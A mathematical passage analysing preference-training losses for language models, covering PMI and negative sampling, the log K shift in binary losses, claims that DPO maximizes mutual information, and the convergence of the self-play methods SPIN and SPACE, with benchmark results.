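PMI is zero if $w$ and $c$ occur together as often as they would if they were independent, and positive if they occur together more often. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, with $w$ in 1,000 of them, $c$ in 2,000, and both in 40. If the words were independent, we would expect them to occur together twice, so the PMI is $\log 20\approx3.0$. With $K=5$, the pair appears about 10 times as a negative, and the score is $\log(40/10)\approx1.4$, which is $\log 20-\log 5$. The last form of the definition shows that PMI is a log density ratio with $p^+=P(c\mid w)$ and $q=P(c)$.

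The result requires negatives drawn in proportion to how often each context word occurs (the unigram distribution). Word2vec raised those frequencies to the power 3/4, which changes the denominator. The vectors also need enough dimensions for every dot product to vary independently. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the proof assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words or contexts, though later work relaxed this. Levy and Goldberg's own experiments fell far short of this, with 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions. Even so, the 1,000-dimensional vectors came within 6% to 7.4% of the best possible value of the objective, depending on $K$, while the 100-dimensional vectors fell 8% to 39% short. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reproduce.

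### A language model built from PMI

PMI is a log ratio of probabilities rather than a probability, so it was not obvious that negative sampling could train a language model. Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, argued that it could do so only in a special case. If $e^{f}$ is supposed to be the probability of a word, the correct classifier compares it with $K\,q(w)$, but negative sampling compares it with 1. The two agree only if the noise is uniform and $K$ equals the vocabulary size, so that $K\,q(w)=1$ for every word.

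Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger (2016), in *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling*, kept the training loss and changed how they used the result. They let $c$ stand for all the preceding words and read the score as a shifted PMI. Solving for the probability of the next word gives

$$p(w\mid c)\;\propto\;p(w)\,e^{f(w,c)}.$$

The shift multiplies every word's weight by the same factor, $1/K$, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. Melamud and colleagues found that leaving out the factor $p(w)$ gave poor results, so Dyer's objection was correct for the unmodified scores.

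They trained recurrent networks with this method and with noise-contrastive estimation. On the Penn Treebank, which has about 929,000 training words, the PMI model had a perplexity of 98.35 and the noise-contrastive model 104.33. On a dataset of about 800 million words, the perplexities were 65.84 and 69.28. These were small models. A shorter account, *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger, 2017), cites a much better contemporary result of 78.4 on the Penn Treebank, from a larger network trained with a full softmax.

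Their analysis also covers vectors with too few dimensions to reach every PMI value. The loss then stays above the minimum it could reach with enough dimensions. The gap is the KL divergence between the correct probabilities of the positive and negative labels and the probabilities the scores imply, averaged over the training pairs. Training therefore finds the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the correct ones, with frequent pairs counting for more.

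### Why a policy cannot absorb the shift

Melamud and colleagues could ignore $\log K$ because their scores were unconstrained during training and were normalized only afterwards. In preference training, the score is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $\pi$ must sum to one throughout training. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax loss, so the shift matters only for the binary loss.

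When $\beta=1$ and the negatives come from the reference policy, the ideal score requires $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})-\log K$, or $\pi(y)=p^+(y)/K$. These values sum to $1/K$, but a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so no policy can match them when $K>1$.

In the two-answer example, let $a$ again be the probability of A. Leaving out terms that do not depend on $a$, the average binary loss is

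$$-0.8\log a-0.2\log(1-a)+\left(0.8+\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\log(1+2a)+\left(0.2+\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\log(3-2a).$$

Minimizing this numerically gives the last two columns of the table.

| K | Ideal values for A and B | Their sum | Best policy's probability of A | Its odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1 | 0.800 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.927 | about 13 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.05, 0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0.981 | about 52 to 1 |

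In every row, 80% of the positives are A and the negatives are evenly split. The policy becomes much more extreme as the number of negatives grows, because the negatives contribute $\frac{K}{2}[\log(1+2a)+\log(3-2a)]$ to the loss. This term is about $0.69K$ when the policy gives both answers equal probability, and about $0.55K$ when it gives either answer all the probability. More negatives therefore push the policy harder toward a single answer, which is A because most of the positives are A. For large $K$, the probability of B is roughly $0.3/K$.

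With more possible answers, the loss can favor a worse policy, one that puts most of its probability on an answer that never appears among the positives. Suppose a third answer, C, is never a positive and has a probability of 0.001 under the reference, while A and B split the remaining probability equally. With $K=4$, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 has an average loss of about 2.37, while the best policy that avoids C has a loss of about 3.13. Probability placed on C barely raises the loss because C is almost never sampled as a negative. Training that starts from the reference lowers C's probability at first, so it may not reach this solution, but a language model has a vast number of responses like C.

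### Removing the shift

One remedy is to subtract $\log K$ from the score inside the sigmoid:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(f(x,y^+)-\log K\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma\big(\log K-f(x,y_i^-)\big)\right].$$

The classifier's input is then the log density ratio minus $\log K$, as it should be, and $f$ is the log density ratio without that shift. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for negatives sampled from the model.

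The alternative is to keep the sigmoid unchanged and multiply each negative's term by $1/K$, so that the negatives' weights sum to one. The average loss is then the same as with a single negative. Chen and colleagues use this weighting in NCA, the binary counterpart of their softmax method. In the example with $\beta=1$, either correction brings the probability of A back to 0.8 for every $K$.

Both changes also remove the binary loss's imbalance between upward and downward pushes at the start of training. With eight negatives, subtracting $\log 8$ gives each direction a total weight of 8/9, the same as in the softmax loss. Dividing the negatives' terms by 8 gives each direction a total weight of 1/2.

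Only some constants inside the sigmoid have this effect. Jung and colleagues subtract the midpoint between the average positive and average negative scores. In the example, that midpoint is about −0.02 at the correct policy, so it does not supply the shift of $\log 4$, which is about 1.39. The adjustable constant in Ma and Collins's binary objective could absorb a missing $\log K$. When $\beta$ is not 1, however, the ideal scores fail to give a normalized policy even with one negative, and none of these corrections solves that separate problem.

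### What the PMI is between

With the shift removed, the score is a log density ratio. The source of the negatives determines whether this ratio is also the PMI of the prompt and the response, as in word2vec.

If the negatives for a prompt are responses to randomly chosen prompts, they follow $p(y)$, the distribution of responses over all prompts. The log density ratio is then $\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$, the PMI of prompt and response. *PromptNCE* (2026) gives the corresponding result for picking the true answer from a line-up. When the distractors come from $p(y)$, the correct probability that a candidate is the true answer determines that candidate's PMI with the prompt, up to a constant shared by all the candidates.

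Training with negatives of this kind favours responses specific to the prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common prompts, and "It depends" makes up 20% of the good answers to each, so its PMI with every prompt is zero. An answer that makes up 20% of the good answers to one prompt and never occurs elsewhere has a PMI of $\log 1000\approx6.9$ with that prompt. At $\beta=1$, training would multiply the odds of the specific answer over the generic one by 1,000, although people gave both equally often for that prompt.

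*Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) compares preferred responses with rejected responses to related prompts. Because the negatives include only rejected responses, and only from related prompts, the score need not equal the PMI. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) computes the PMI, $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi(y))$, from the policy itself rather than from negatives, and uses the difference in PMI between the preferred and rejected responses to adjust the training margin.

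Most preference training uses negatives for the same prompt. In that case $p(y)$ does not enter at all, and the relevant PMI is between the response and its label. Mix the positives and negatives for a prompt in the proportion 1 to $K$, and call the resulting distribution $m(y)=(p^+(y)+K\,q(y))/(K+1)$. Then

$$\log\frac{p^+(y)}{q(y)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p^+(y)}{m(y)}}_{\text{PMI with "positive"}}-\underbrace{\log\frac{q(y)}{m(y)}}_{\text{PMI with "negative"}}.$$

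The mixture cancels when we subtract the PMI with "negative" from the PMI with "positive", so the difference is the same for every $K$. In the example with one negative, A makes up 65% of the mixture. Its PMI with "positive" is $\log(0.8/0.65)\approx0.21$ and its PMI with "negative" is $\log(0.5/0.65)\approx-0.26$. The difference is 0.47, which is the log of A's density ratio, 1.6.

### Testing the claim that DPO maximizes mutual information

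*Mutual information* is the average PMI over the pairs that occur, and measures how much one variable reveals about another. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, describe DPO as maximizing the mutual information between a response and its preference label, given the prompt. They start from InfoNCE, a softmax loss used to estimate mutual information, and recover the DPO loss by inserting DPO's score. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same interpretation.

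The two formulas match, but the data differ. To estimate this mutual information, InfoNCE has to distinguish real response–label pairs from pairs in which the response and the label are drawn independently. The responses alone have the same distribution in both groups, and DPO's score does not depend on the label, so it could not tell the groups apart. The resulting lower bound on the mutual information would be zero.

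DPO can learn something because its rejected response comes only from the rejected responses, rather than being drawn independently from the mixture, which makes the task easier. In the two-answer example with source labels and the even sampler, the lowest possible DPO loss is about 0.597. InfoNCE's bound, $\log 2$ minus the loss, would then be 0.096. But the mutual information between response and label is only 0.051 when half the responses are positives, so the DPO loss does not provide a lower bound here. Comparison labels give the same loss and an even smaller mutual information, 0.046.

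Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, show that the best value of the softmax loss gives a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much $p^+$ and $q$ differ. This divergence never exceeds $\mathrm{KL}(p^+\,\|\,q)$, which is 0.193 in the example. The KL divergence, averaged over prompts, equals the mutual information of prompt and response only if $q$ is $p(y)$, and the loss underestimates it for any finite number of candidates. For a true value of 2 bits, Ryu and colleagues show that the estimate is at most about 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

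They also propose a correction, an extra "anchor" class in which every candidate is a negative. This class sets the constant that the softmax loss leaves undetermined, and it made their estimates of mutual information more accurate. It did not improve the image or text representations they trained for other tasks. They therefore attribute the success of contrastive learning to the density ratios it learns rather than to accurate estimates of mutual information.

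The same condition on $q$ applies to *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complex instructions. It presents its loss as a bound on the mutual information between an instruction and its correct responses, and says extra negatives help by tightening the bound. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) explains that such a bound requires negatives drawn from the marginal distribution $p(y)$. If the negatives are faulty answers to the same instruction, adding more of them tightens a bound on a different quantity. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) refers to mutual information between the policy and the distribution of chosen responses, but mutual information is defined for two variables with a joint distribution, and the loss compares two distributions of responses.

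The word "maximizes" is also a problem because the mutual information between responses and labels is fixed once the dataset is fixed. Training can improve an estimate of that mutual information but cannot increase it.

In the proof for their own method, Xiao and colleagues use the ratio $\log(p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which fits the analysis here when the negatives come from the reference. Their loss for a pair is

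$$-\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

If the rejected responses are sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the second term averages to $\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=1$ for every policy. The rest of the loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the positives, with $p^+$ as its target.

In the main InfoPO experiments, the rejected responses came from a mix of other models, so the second term could have an effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 49.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after InfoPO and 38.7% after DPO. CPO, a preference method with an added supervised fine-tuning term, scored 46.9%, so much of the gain in mathematics may come from training directly on the preferred responses. That explanation does not fit the results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, where InfoPO had a win rate of 26.6%,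 DPO 15.5% and CPO 8.1%.

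## When the negatives come from the policy itself

So far the negative sampler $q$ has stayed fixed during training. When the negatives are the model's own answers, $q$ changes as the model learns, and so does the ratio $p^+/q$ that the score has to match. In the two-answer example with source labels, a policy that has reached odds of 4 to 1 produces negatives with the same odds as the positives. The ratio is then 1 for both answers, so a classifier can no longer distinguish positives from negatives. The final policy depends on how often developers draw new negatives and whether they update the reference policy at the same time.

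### One step with fresh negatives

*On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2014) studied *self-contrastive estimation*, the extreme case of noise-contrastive estimation in which the noise comes from a fresh copy of the model at every step. The idea is that a classifier can separate real data from crude noise without learning much about the data, so the model should learn more from realistic noise.

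Take the binary loss with one negative and $\beta=1$, and let a frozen copy of the current policy serve as both reference and sampler. Every score is then zero, and $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so the gradient of the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The second average is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

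What remains is half the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss, $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}\log\pi(y)$.

The copy has to stay frozen while we take the derivative. If it changed with the policy, the classifier would output 1/2 for any parameters, and the gradient would be zero. We also can't track progress by watching the loss, because the model matches its copy at the start of every step, so the loss always starts at $2\log 2$.

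The same argument covers the softmax loss with $K$ negatives. When all scores are zero, each of the $K+1$ candidates has probability $1/(K+1)$, and the expected gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]+\frac{\beta K}{K+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

Again the second term is zero, so the step is $\beta K/(K+1)$ times the supervised fine-tuning step. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is 0.05 with one negative and about 0.09 with eight. In the two-answer example, if the policy's log odds are its only parameter, the supervised fine-tuning step pushes them up by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With $K=1$ and $\beta=1$, the DPO step pushes them up by 1/2 on the 40% of pairs where A beats B and down by 1/2 on the 10% where B beats A. The total is 0.15, which is half the supervised fine-tuning step, as the formula gives.

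For the binary loss with the $\log K$ correction, Gutmann and colleagues derive the factor $K/(K+1)$. Without the correction, the factor is 1/2 for every $K$, because the extra weight on the negatives multiplies an average of zero. The correction therefore changes the length of the expected first step but not its direction. It can change the direction only once several steps share the same negatives.

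The negatives cancel only on average, so a real step is a supervised fine-tuning step plus noise. Drawing new samples at every step is also slow. Gutmann and colleagues point out that we can keep using samples from an older copy of the model. The estimate remains valid, as with any fixed noise distribution, but the updates no longer follow the likelihood gradient. Language-model developers usually work this way, in rounds of many steps, so the result depends on the combined effect of the steps in a round.

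### Updating the sampler and the reference together

In SPIN, the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generates the negatives at the start of each round and also becomes the reference. Setting $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}=\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the general formula for the target gives

$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y)+\frac1\beta\log p^+(y)+\text{constant}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove this update in their SPIN paper. If $\pi_{\text{old}}=p^+$, then $\pi_{\text{new}}=p^+$, so the distribution of the positives is a fixed point for every $\beta$.

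Whether training reaches that point depends on $\beta$. For any two answers, the error is the difference between the policy's log odds and those of the positives. Subtracting $\log p^+$ from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the error by $1-1/\beta$. The table shows the two-answer example starting from even odds, assuming that every round finds the exact minimum.

| β | Error multiplied by | Odds of A to B after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
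|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 6.3 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 4.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.1 | −9 | about 10⁶ to 1 | 1 to about 10⁴⁸ | about 10⁴³⁹ to 1 |

Exact rounds converge only if $\beta$ is greater than 1/2. When $\beta$ is between 1/2 and 1, the policy overshoots in alternating directions, by less each round. At 1/2 it alternates forever, and below 1/2 the overshoots grow.

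Chen and colleagues infer from the update that SPIN "naturally converges" to the human distribution. Their main theorem establishes where training can stop. If the policy equals $p^+$, it already minimizes the next round's loss; otherwise, some choice of $\beta$ lets the next round improve it. Neither statement implies that the rounds approach $p^+$, and at $\beta=0.1$, the value used in all but the last round of their experiments, exact rounds would not approach it.

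Their training was stable because it did not solve each round exactly. Suppose that each round moves the log odds a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the target. The error is then multiplied by $1-\eta/\beta$, and the rounds converge if $\eta<2\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, they converge only if each round goes less than a fifth of the way, and a round that goes exactly a tenth lands on $p^+$. SPIN's rounds lasted two epochs at a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ at first and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in the last two rounds. For the final round, Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 5.0, where even an exact solution would remove only a fifth of the remaining error.

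The DPO loss doesn't indicate the right place to stop. In the example at $\beta=0.1$, the policy passes through odds of 4 to 1 on its way to a million to 1. At 4 to 1, the loss has fallen by only about a fifth of the amount it can fall.

From the second round on, SPIN also reuses the previous round's negatives, so its sampler is an even mixture of the last two policies. The fixed point is still $p^+$, and a linear approximation around it gives the same threshold, $\beta>1/2$, for exact rounds.

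### Keeping the original reference

Developers can instead keep the original model as the reference and renew only the negatives. A fixed point then has to satisfy $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p^+/\pi)^{1/\beta}$. Collecting the powers of $\pi$ on one side gives

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}\;p^+(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}.$$

The exponents are both positive and sum to one, so the policy's odds always lie between those of the reference and those of the positives. In the two-answer example, they are $4^{1/(1+\beta)}$ to 1, which is 2 to 1 at $\beta=1$ and about 3.5 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$. This policy also minimizes

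$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^+)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

so $\beta$ works as a penalty for leaving the reference.

Lowering $\beta$ therefore has the opposite effect to the one it has with fixed negatives. In the earlier example, the reference answers A 99% of the time and 95% of the positives are A. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy almost always answers B if the negatives come from the reference, but only 4.3% of the time if they come from the policy itself, which is close to the 5% of positives that are B.

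The policy stops short of $p^+$. If it reached 4 to 1 in the two-answer example, its negatives would have the same distribution as the positives. The target would then be the reference policy, so training would move the policy back toward even odds.

This arrangement is harder to stabilize with exact rounds. Each round multiplies the policy's distance from the fixed point, in log odds, by $-1/\beta$, so $\beta$ has to be greater than 1 for the policy to converge. At $\beta=1$, the policy in the example alternates between odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, because negatives with 1 to 1 odds move it to the positives' odds, and negatives with 4 to 1 odds move it back to the reference.

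| | Sampler and reference both updated | Only the sampler updated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | $p^+$ | between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $p^+$ |
| Error multiplied by, exact rounds | $1-1/\beta$ | $-1/\beta$ |
| Exact rounds converge if | $\beta>1/2$ | $\beta>1$ |
| Partial rounds converge if | $\eta<2\beta$ | $\eta<2\beta/(1+\beta)$ |

These limits disappear if the sampler matches the policy at every small step. In the two-answer example, the upward push on A's odds weakens steadily as the odds rise and turns downward past the fixed point, so the odds converge to that point for any $\beta$ if the steps are small enough.

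All of this holds for the softmax loss with any number of negatives. With the binary loss, the correction for $\log K$ is essential when the rounds are long. Suppose the policy, the reference and the sampler all equal $p^+$. The uncorrected loss has zero gradient there, as shown above, but its second derivative is proportional to $\beta(K+1)-2(K-1)$. At $\beta=1$ this is negative for more than three negatives, so $p^+$ is a local maximum of the loss, and training that starts slightly to one side moves further away. In the example with $K=4$, A's probability moves from 0.8 to either about 0.88 or about 0.27 within one round. At $\beta=0.1$, two negatives are enough to make $p^+$ unstable.

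### SPIN and SPACE in experiments

Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 dialogues generated by a commercial model. They took 50,000 prompts from the same collection and used its responses as positives, so the "human" answers came from another AI. The model's average score on six benchmarks started at 58.14 and rose over four rounds to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs rated by GPT-4 raised the same starting model's average to 61.31. SPIN's largest gains were on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (43.73 to 54.90), and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K (26.76 to 38.97), while general knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by about a point.

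SPACE, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, also updates the sampler and the reference every round. It replaces the DPO loss with the binary loss, corrected for $\log K$, and its score has no scale factor, so $\beta=1$. Every round's exact target is then $p^+$ for any number of negatives.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for five rounds on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, with one negative per positive. The models were Mistral-7B, a base model without any fine-tuning, and Zephyr-7B, the fine-tuned model from the SPIN experiments. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

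| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| SPIN, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |

SPACE improved in every round, whereas SPIN peaked in the third and then declined. With each method at its best, SPACE led by 3.1 points on the base model but only 0.75 on the fine-tuned one. About three quarters of SPACE's gain on Mistral-7B came from three of the ten benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions (23.63 to 35.90), TruthfulQA (42.62 to 51.86) and GSM8K (37.68 to 46.02).

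Wang and colleagues also adapted two other preference losses, IPO and SimPO, to the model's own negatives. On Mistral-7B, the IPO version stayed close to its starting average. The SimPO version finished at 49.36, its highest average, but one of the ten scores in that average was about nine points higher than in every earlier round. Without that jump, its average would have declined too.

A further experiment varied the number of negatives on Mistral-7B, keeping the same 50,000 positives.

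| Negatives per positive | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 51.25 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 11.3 |
| 7 | 51.06 | 51.67 | 51.75 | 18.4 |

More negatives helped in the first round and made no difference by the third, as one would expect if they change the speed of learning but not the target. Most of the first-round gain from three negatives came from IFEval, which rose to 36.05 instead of 26.96. There was also a trade-off between benchmarks even though the averages were similar. In the second round, seven negatives gave a higher IFEval score than one (40.64 against 31.51) but a lower GSM8K score (41.32 against 45.41).

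### Does SPIN's objective become empty?

Wang and colleagues attribute SPIN's decline to its loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores of the real response $y$ and the generated response $y'$. If the two responses are identical, the gap is zero for every policy, so the loss is constant and, they argue, any policy minimizes it. SPACE's loss has a separate term for each response, so it still depends on the policy in this case.

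The flaw is in the step from distributions to samples. When the policy has reached $p^+$, the real and generated responses follow the same distribution, but the two responses in a given pair usually differ. In the two-answer example, 32% of pairs are still mixed, half of them with A as the positive and half with B. Let $g$ be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss on these pairs is

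$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(g)-\log\sigma(-g)\big]\;\ge\;-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2.$$

This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values at $g$ and $-g$ is at least its value at the midpoint, zero. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so equality holds only at $g=0$, where the policy stays at $p^+$. Chen and colleagues had already given this proof for any number of responses. So a policy that has reached $p^+$ stays there under SPIN. Wang and colleagues prove the same property for SPACE, but they count it as an advantage over SPIN.

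The objection does apply to a linear loss. The expected difference in score between two responses drawn from the same distribution is zero, whatever the scores are, so a linear loss would be constant at convergence. SPIN's theory allows linear losses, but its experiments used the logistic loss.

SPIN's loss does rise as the policy moves away from $p^+$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it is very flat. Near $p^+$, both SPIN's loss and SPACE's with one negative exceed their minimum by about a quarter of the variance of the scores. SPIN's scores are proportional to $\beta$, so their variance is proportional to $\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$ the curvature of SPIN's loss is therefore a hundredth of SPACE's, and at $\beta=1$ the two would be equal. In the example, doubling the policy's odds from 4 to 8 raises SPIN's loss by about 0.0002 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about 0.019 at $\beta=1$.

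With limited data, sampling errors can easily outweigh such a small difference. Suppose the policy equals $p^+$ and we draw 1,000 pairs for the one prompt. We expect 160 mixed pairs of each kind, but chance typically shifts the log of their ratio by about 0.11. The best gap between the scores shifts by the same amount, and dividing by $\beta$ gives the shift in the policy's log odds. The fitted odds are therefore off by about 12% at $\beta=1$ and by a factor of three at $\beta=0.1$.

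Real training is noisier still, since each prompt comes with one real response and one or two generated ones. Once the model has converged, chance determines which response is labeled positive, but every step still raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. SPACE has the same problem, but its larger $\beta$ makes the changes smaller.

Overshooting is the other likely cause, and the scores are consistent with it. Wang and colleagues found that in SPIN's first round the average score of the real responses fell, while that of the generated ones fell faster. They regard the decline as a defect of gap-based losses, but the exact target at $\beta=0.1$ also lowers the positives' average score. In the two-answer example, a policy with odds of a million to 1 gives the positives an average score of −0.21, because a fifth of them are B, which has become extremely unlikely. The first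 step of a round raises the positives' average likelihood in expectation, so a decline has to begin later, as it does when a policy passes $p^+$. In SPACE's first round the real responses' scores rose, and in the next two they hovered around zero.

The timing of SPIN's decline also suggests that $\beta$ may matter. On Zephyr-7B, SPIN improved for three rounds in both papers. In the fourth round it gained 0.19 points in the original experiments and lost 0.47 in the later ones, which used a different set of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5.0 in that round. Since SPACE differs from SPIN's usual setting in both $\beta$ and the loss, we would need a run of SPIN at $\beta=1$ to tell which of the two accounts for SPACE's stability.

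*Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by the same group, repeats the argument about identical responses and adds a second comparison, in which the current policy's answer should beat one from the initial policy. It also drops the reference, because the authors observed that real responses in SPIN could have higher scores than generated ones but lower likelihoods. The added term keeps the loss from becoming constant, but without a reference the fixed point is no longer $p^+$. In the two-answer example with a score of $\log\pi$, the fixed point is 2 to 1, whatever the weight on the second comparison. On benchmarks, the method still performed about as well with a quarter of the annotated data as supervised fine-tuning did with the full set, and better on some tasks.

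### What the negatives add to supervised fine-tuning

At $\beta=1$, with unlimited data and capacity, the model's own negatives add nothing to supervised fine-tuning. In practice, methods that use them often do better than supervised fine-tuning alone. When Chen and colleagues gave their starting model one more epoch of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat200k, its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23, while a single round of SPIN raised it to 60.80. Wang and colleagues found that two rounds of SPACE on 50,000 responses gave Mistral-7B a higher average score than supervised fine-tuning on 200,000, and that a second pass of fine-tuning over those 200,000 brought little further improvement.

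SPACE's gradient suggests a reason. Within a round it is

$$-\sum_y w(y)\,\big[p^+(y)-\pi(y)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y),\qquad w(y)=\frac{K\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi(y)+K\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

The paper's theorem has the previous policy inside the brackets, but its proof gives the current one. The gradient of supervised fine-tuning differs only in that $w(y)=1$ for every response. Here, $w(y)$ starts at $K/(K+1)$ and shrinks as a response becomes more likely than it was at the start of the round.

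An answer's weight shrinks quickly when the answer is long. If training raises the log-probability of each word in a 200-word answer by 0.05, the answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and with $K=1$ its weight drops to about 1/22,000. SPACE in effect stops training on an answer after a slight improvement and returns to it in the next round, which may prevent the memorization that makes repeated supervised fine-tuning unproductive. With SPIN at $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability can change ten times as much before the gradient shrinks to the same degree.

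This would also explain why starting a new round helps when extending the current one does not. Both groups trained for extra epochs on the first round's negatives and found that performance levelled off below what a second round achieved. Since the exact target at $\beta=1$ is the same for old and new negatives, new negatives must help SPACE by changing how training approaches that target. Gutmann and colleagues explain the effect more generally, arguing that once the noise includes everything the model has learned, the classifier can improve only by finding what the model still misses.

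A method with explicitly the same objective as supervised fine-tuning offers a more direct test. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, train a model to pick the right answer out of all possible texts, by minimizing

$$-\log\pi(y^+)+\tau\log\sum_{y}\pi(y)^{1/\tau}.$$

The minimum is at $\pi\propto(p^+)^{\tau}$. Of the temperatures tested ($\tau$ = 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0), 1.0 worked best. But at $\tau=1$ the sum is the total probability of all texts, which is always 1, so the second term vanishes, leaving only supervised fine-tuning.

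Nobody can compute the sum, so the researchers estimated it from a few answers sampled from the original model, weighting each by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the sampler. To get bad answers, they told the sampler that it was "an unhelpful assistant". The negatives' contribution to the gradient would average to zero with enough samples, but it may not with only two, particularly since the original model rarely produces the answers that the trained model has come to prefer. The net effect is probably to push the trained model away from the bad answers that the original model does produce.

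Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with 61,000 examples, and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 61.79, their method 62.84, and SPIN, given the same negatives as their method, 57.80. SPIN trailed supervised fine-tuning almost entirely because of IFEval, where it scored 23.11 compared with 49.72. On the other six benchmarks, their averages were within a quarter of a point of each other. SPIN did little to improve IFEval scores in the SPACE experiments on Mistral-7B either, which suggests that it depends on an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to follow instructions.

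The method's performance depended heavily on how it approximated the sum. It normally smooths its estimate with a running average for each prompt. When Guo and colleagues used only the current samples instead, the average score dropped from 62.84 to 52.45, a much larger change than the one-point gain over supervised fine-tuning, although the exact objective was the same. The number of negatives had little effect, and the average score was 62.33 with one, 62.84 with two and 62.47 with four.

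## When the winner is picked from the policy's own samples

With source labels, the positives come from a distribution $p^+$ that training cannot change, so a policy that imitates it can stop changing once it matches $p^+$. Comparison labels provide no such fixed distribution. If the policy writes all the candidates and a judge picks one, the winners change whenever the policy does, and what the policy learns depends mainly on how the judge chooses.

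### A judge who follows a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, describes choices between two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends it to longer line-ups. Each response has a reward $r$, and the judge picks candidate $i$ out of $K+1$ with probability

$$P(i\text{ wins}\mid y_0,\dots,y_K)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two candidates this is $\sigma(r(x,y_0)-r(x,y_1))$, the Bradley–Terry formula. In the two-answer example, the judge prefers A by 4 to 1, so A's reward exceeds B's by $\log 4$. If the candidates are one A and two Bs, A wins with probability 4/6.

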